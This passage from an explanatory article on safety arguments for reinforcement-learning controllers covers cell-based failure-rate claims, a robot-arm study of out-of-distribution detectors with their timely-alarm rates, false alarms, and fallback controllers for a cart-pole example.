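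| Detection | Trials that push the machine out of the covered cells | Engineers choose the pushes, so the trials may miss the departures that occur in service |

Supporting the 0.5% figure with 95% confidence takes about 600 service episodes without a departure. At the same confidence, the 0.03% figure takes about 10,000 episodes without a fall inside the covered cells, and the 90% figure takes 29 successful rescues in a row. Even then, engineers can claim only 85% confidence that all three figures hold, because each has a 5% chance of error.

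Dividing the claim by cells is most useful when the machine will work at several sites, because engineers can calculate the failure rate at each site without rerunning any tests. Suppose the policy fails in 0.01% of episodes that start with a small lean and 2% of those that start with a large one. At a site where large leans make up 0.1% of starts, the failure rate is about 0.012%. At a site where they make up 5%, the rate is about 0.11%, and the claim does not hold.

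In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues divided the inputs of a simple classifier into 62,500 cells and estimated the error rate in each. The plain average was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by expected use raised it to 0.49%, because the errors were concentrated among the most common inputs.

Two steps of their method do not transfer easily to a controller. They made each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct answers, but a controller's states have no correct answers to compare. For cells without data, they assumed the network's most frequent answer was correct, which would be dangerous to assume of a policy in a state it has never visited.

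The weights also need scrutiny. In their underwater docking study, Dong and colleagues obtained the service distribution by starting the robot from random points. They checked that the distribution stabilized as they added samples, but this shows only that they took enough samples from their own procedure. A robot on real missions may approach the cage from quite different directions.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

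The last part of the claim depends on a run-time monitor, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when the current situation looks unlike the data it learned from. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured what such detectors could contribute to safety. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal episodes. Without retraining the policy, they then ran 100 episodes of each of five altered versions of the task. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

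Haider and colleagues compared three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest state in 100 normal episodes, one predicted several steps ahead from the recent sequence, and one used a learned model of the arm's dynamics to predict the next state. For each dangerous drop, they replayed the episode, stopping the arm earlier each time, until they found the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the drop. A detector succeeded only if its alarm came before that moment.

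| Change | Dangerous drops | Preventable by stopping | In time: nearest state | In time: sequence | In time: dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Box moving sideways | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% |
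| Average | | | 52% | 55% | 65% |

The detectors had looked much better, and much more alike, on the standard measure. They scored 0.89 to 0.90 on average, meaning a random step from a changed task had about a 90% chance of looking stranger than a random normal step. But this measure ignores whether the alarm comes in time. A heavy box probably looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, which leaves little time for a warning.

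The results in the table also show why the safety case should include the choice of detector. The nearest-state detector was the best at noticing a box near the table's edge, because the box's position was unusual. It was the worst at noticing the heavy box, which moved unusually but was in a normal position, and a single overall score would not show this difference.

The percentages for the dynamics detector imply that it raised timely alarms for about 122 of the 198 dangerous drops. If stopping the arm had prevented all 122, the share of episodes with a dangerous drop would have fallen from 40% to 15%. That is a large improvement, but the detector also raised alarms in an average of 81% of the episodes without a dangerous drop, and the other two detectors did so in about 85%. An arm that stopped at every alarm would seldom finish its work in changed conditions.

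Part of the problem is that a detector can raise a false alarm at every step. Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 99% of steps in normal episodes counted as familiar. If false alarms were independent, about 40% of normal 50-step episodes would still contain at least one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the useful ones.

False alarms matter even more when dangerous situations are rare. Suppose one service episode in 1,000 is heading for an accident, and a detector catches 65% of these but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 episodes, it would give 65 useful alarms and about 1,000 false ones. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts.

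That paper tested whether a detector improves if it compares how likely each change of state is forwards and in reverse. The comparison did not help, and a simpler version that used only the forward likelihood raised alarms sooner. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution Detection For Reinforcement Learning* reports that leading detectors failed to identify disturbances that are correlated over time, such as a slowly drifting sensor, where each reading differs only slightly from the one before. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, by Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, aims for detection with guarantees and notes that little work exists on detection for reinforcement learning. These papers focus on detection, so the robot arm experiment remains the most direct evidence here on how many accidents an alarm could prevent.

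A detector's training data also determine what it classifies as familiar. Haider and colleagues give three reasons a situation may be unknown to a policy: the environment changed, training never explored that region, or the policy failed to learn or later forgot what to do there. A detector fitted to the whole training log would classify a forgotten state as familiar, as with the pendulum that lost the ability to swing up in one direction. Haider and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting their detector to episodes of the finished policy. For the cart-pole claim, engineers should fit the detector only to data from the cells in which that version of the policy passed its tests.

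### What happens after the alarm

An alarm reduces harm only if the machine can switch to a safer action. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, make this a main branch of their safety argument. They argue that the system must be in a safe configuration, be able to change its behaviour safely as it learns, and otherwise be able to move safely into a fail-safe state. They wrote this for systems that continue to learn in service and left the supporting evidence for later work. If the policy is frozen, the learning requirement applies only when developers install a new version, but the fail-safe requirement still applies to every alarm.

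Stopping worked well for most of the robot arm's tasks but failed with the moving box. Even the earliest stop could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous drops, presumably because the box could slide off the table while the arm was still. Preventing the other 41 would have required a better fallback, such as a controller that blocks or catches the box, rather than a better detector.

The right fallback depends on the machine and its surroundings. A drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, and the San Francisco power cut showed that a stationary car can block an ambulance. For cart-pole, engineers could use a conventional controller designed from the equations of motion, which would not share the gaps in the policy's training. But it can recover only from a limited range of leans and speeds, so they would have to test it from the states in which alarms occur.

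The engineers would also have to test the monitor and the backup controller together. In the written-out claim, the backup controller has to keep the pole from falling in at least 86% of departures to keep the total failure rate within 1 in 1,000. The best detector on the robot arm had an average timely alarm rate of 65%. If the backup controller succeeded in only 65% of departures, the bound on the failure rate would rise to about 0.2%, twice the limit. The engineers would then have to find a better monitor or backup controller, or reduce departures from the covered cells from 0.5% of episodes to 0.2%.
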